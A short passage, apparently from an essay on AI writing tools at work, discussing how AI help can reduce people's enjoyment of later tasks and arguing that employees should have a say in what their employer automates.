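People may also choose more help than they would if they knew its effects. In the office-writing experiments, those who used ChatGPT for one task enjoyed the next one less, which few of them could have anticipated. A tool could make this easier to notice by showing how much of a draft came from the AI.

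People who use AI tools at work may not control the settings. Ranjit and colleagues therefore argue that employees should have a say in which kinds of tasks their employer considers for automation. A copywriter gains little from the option to turn off AI drafts if their manager expects more articles than anyone could write without AI.
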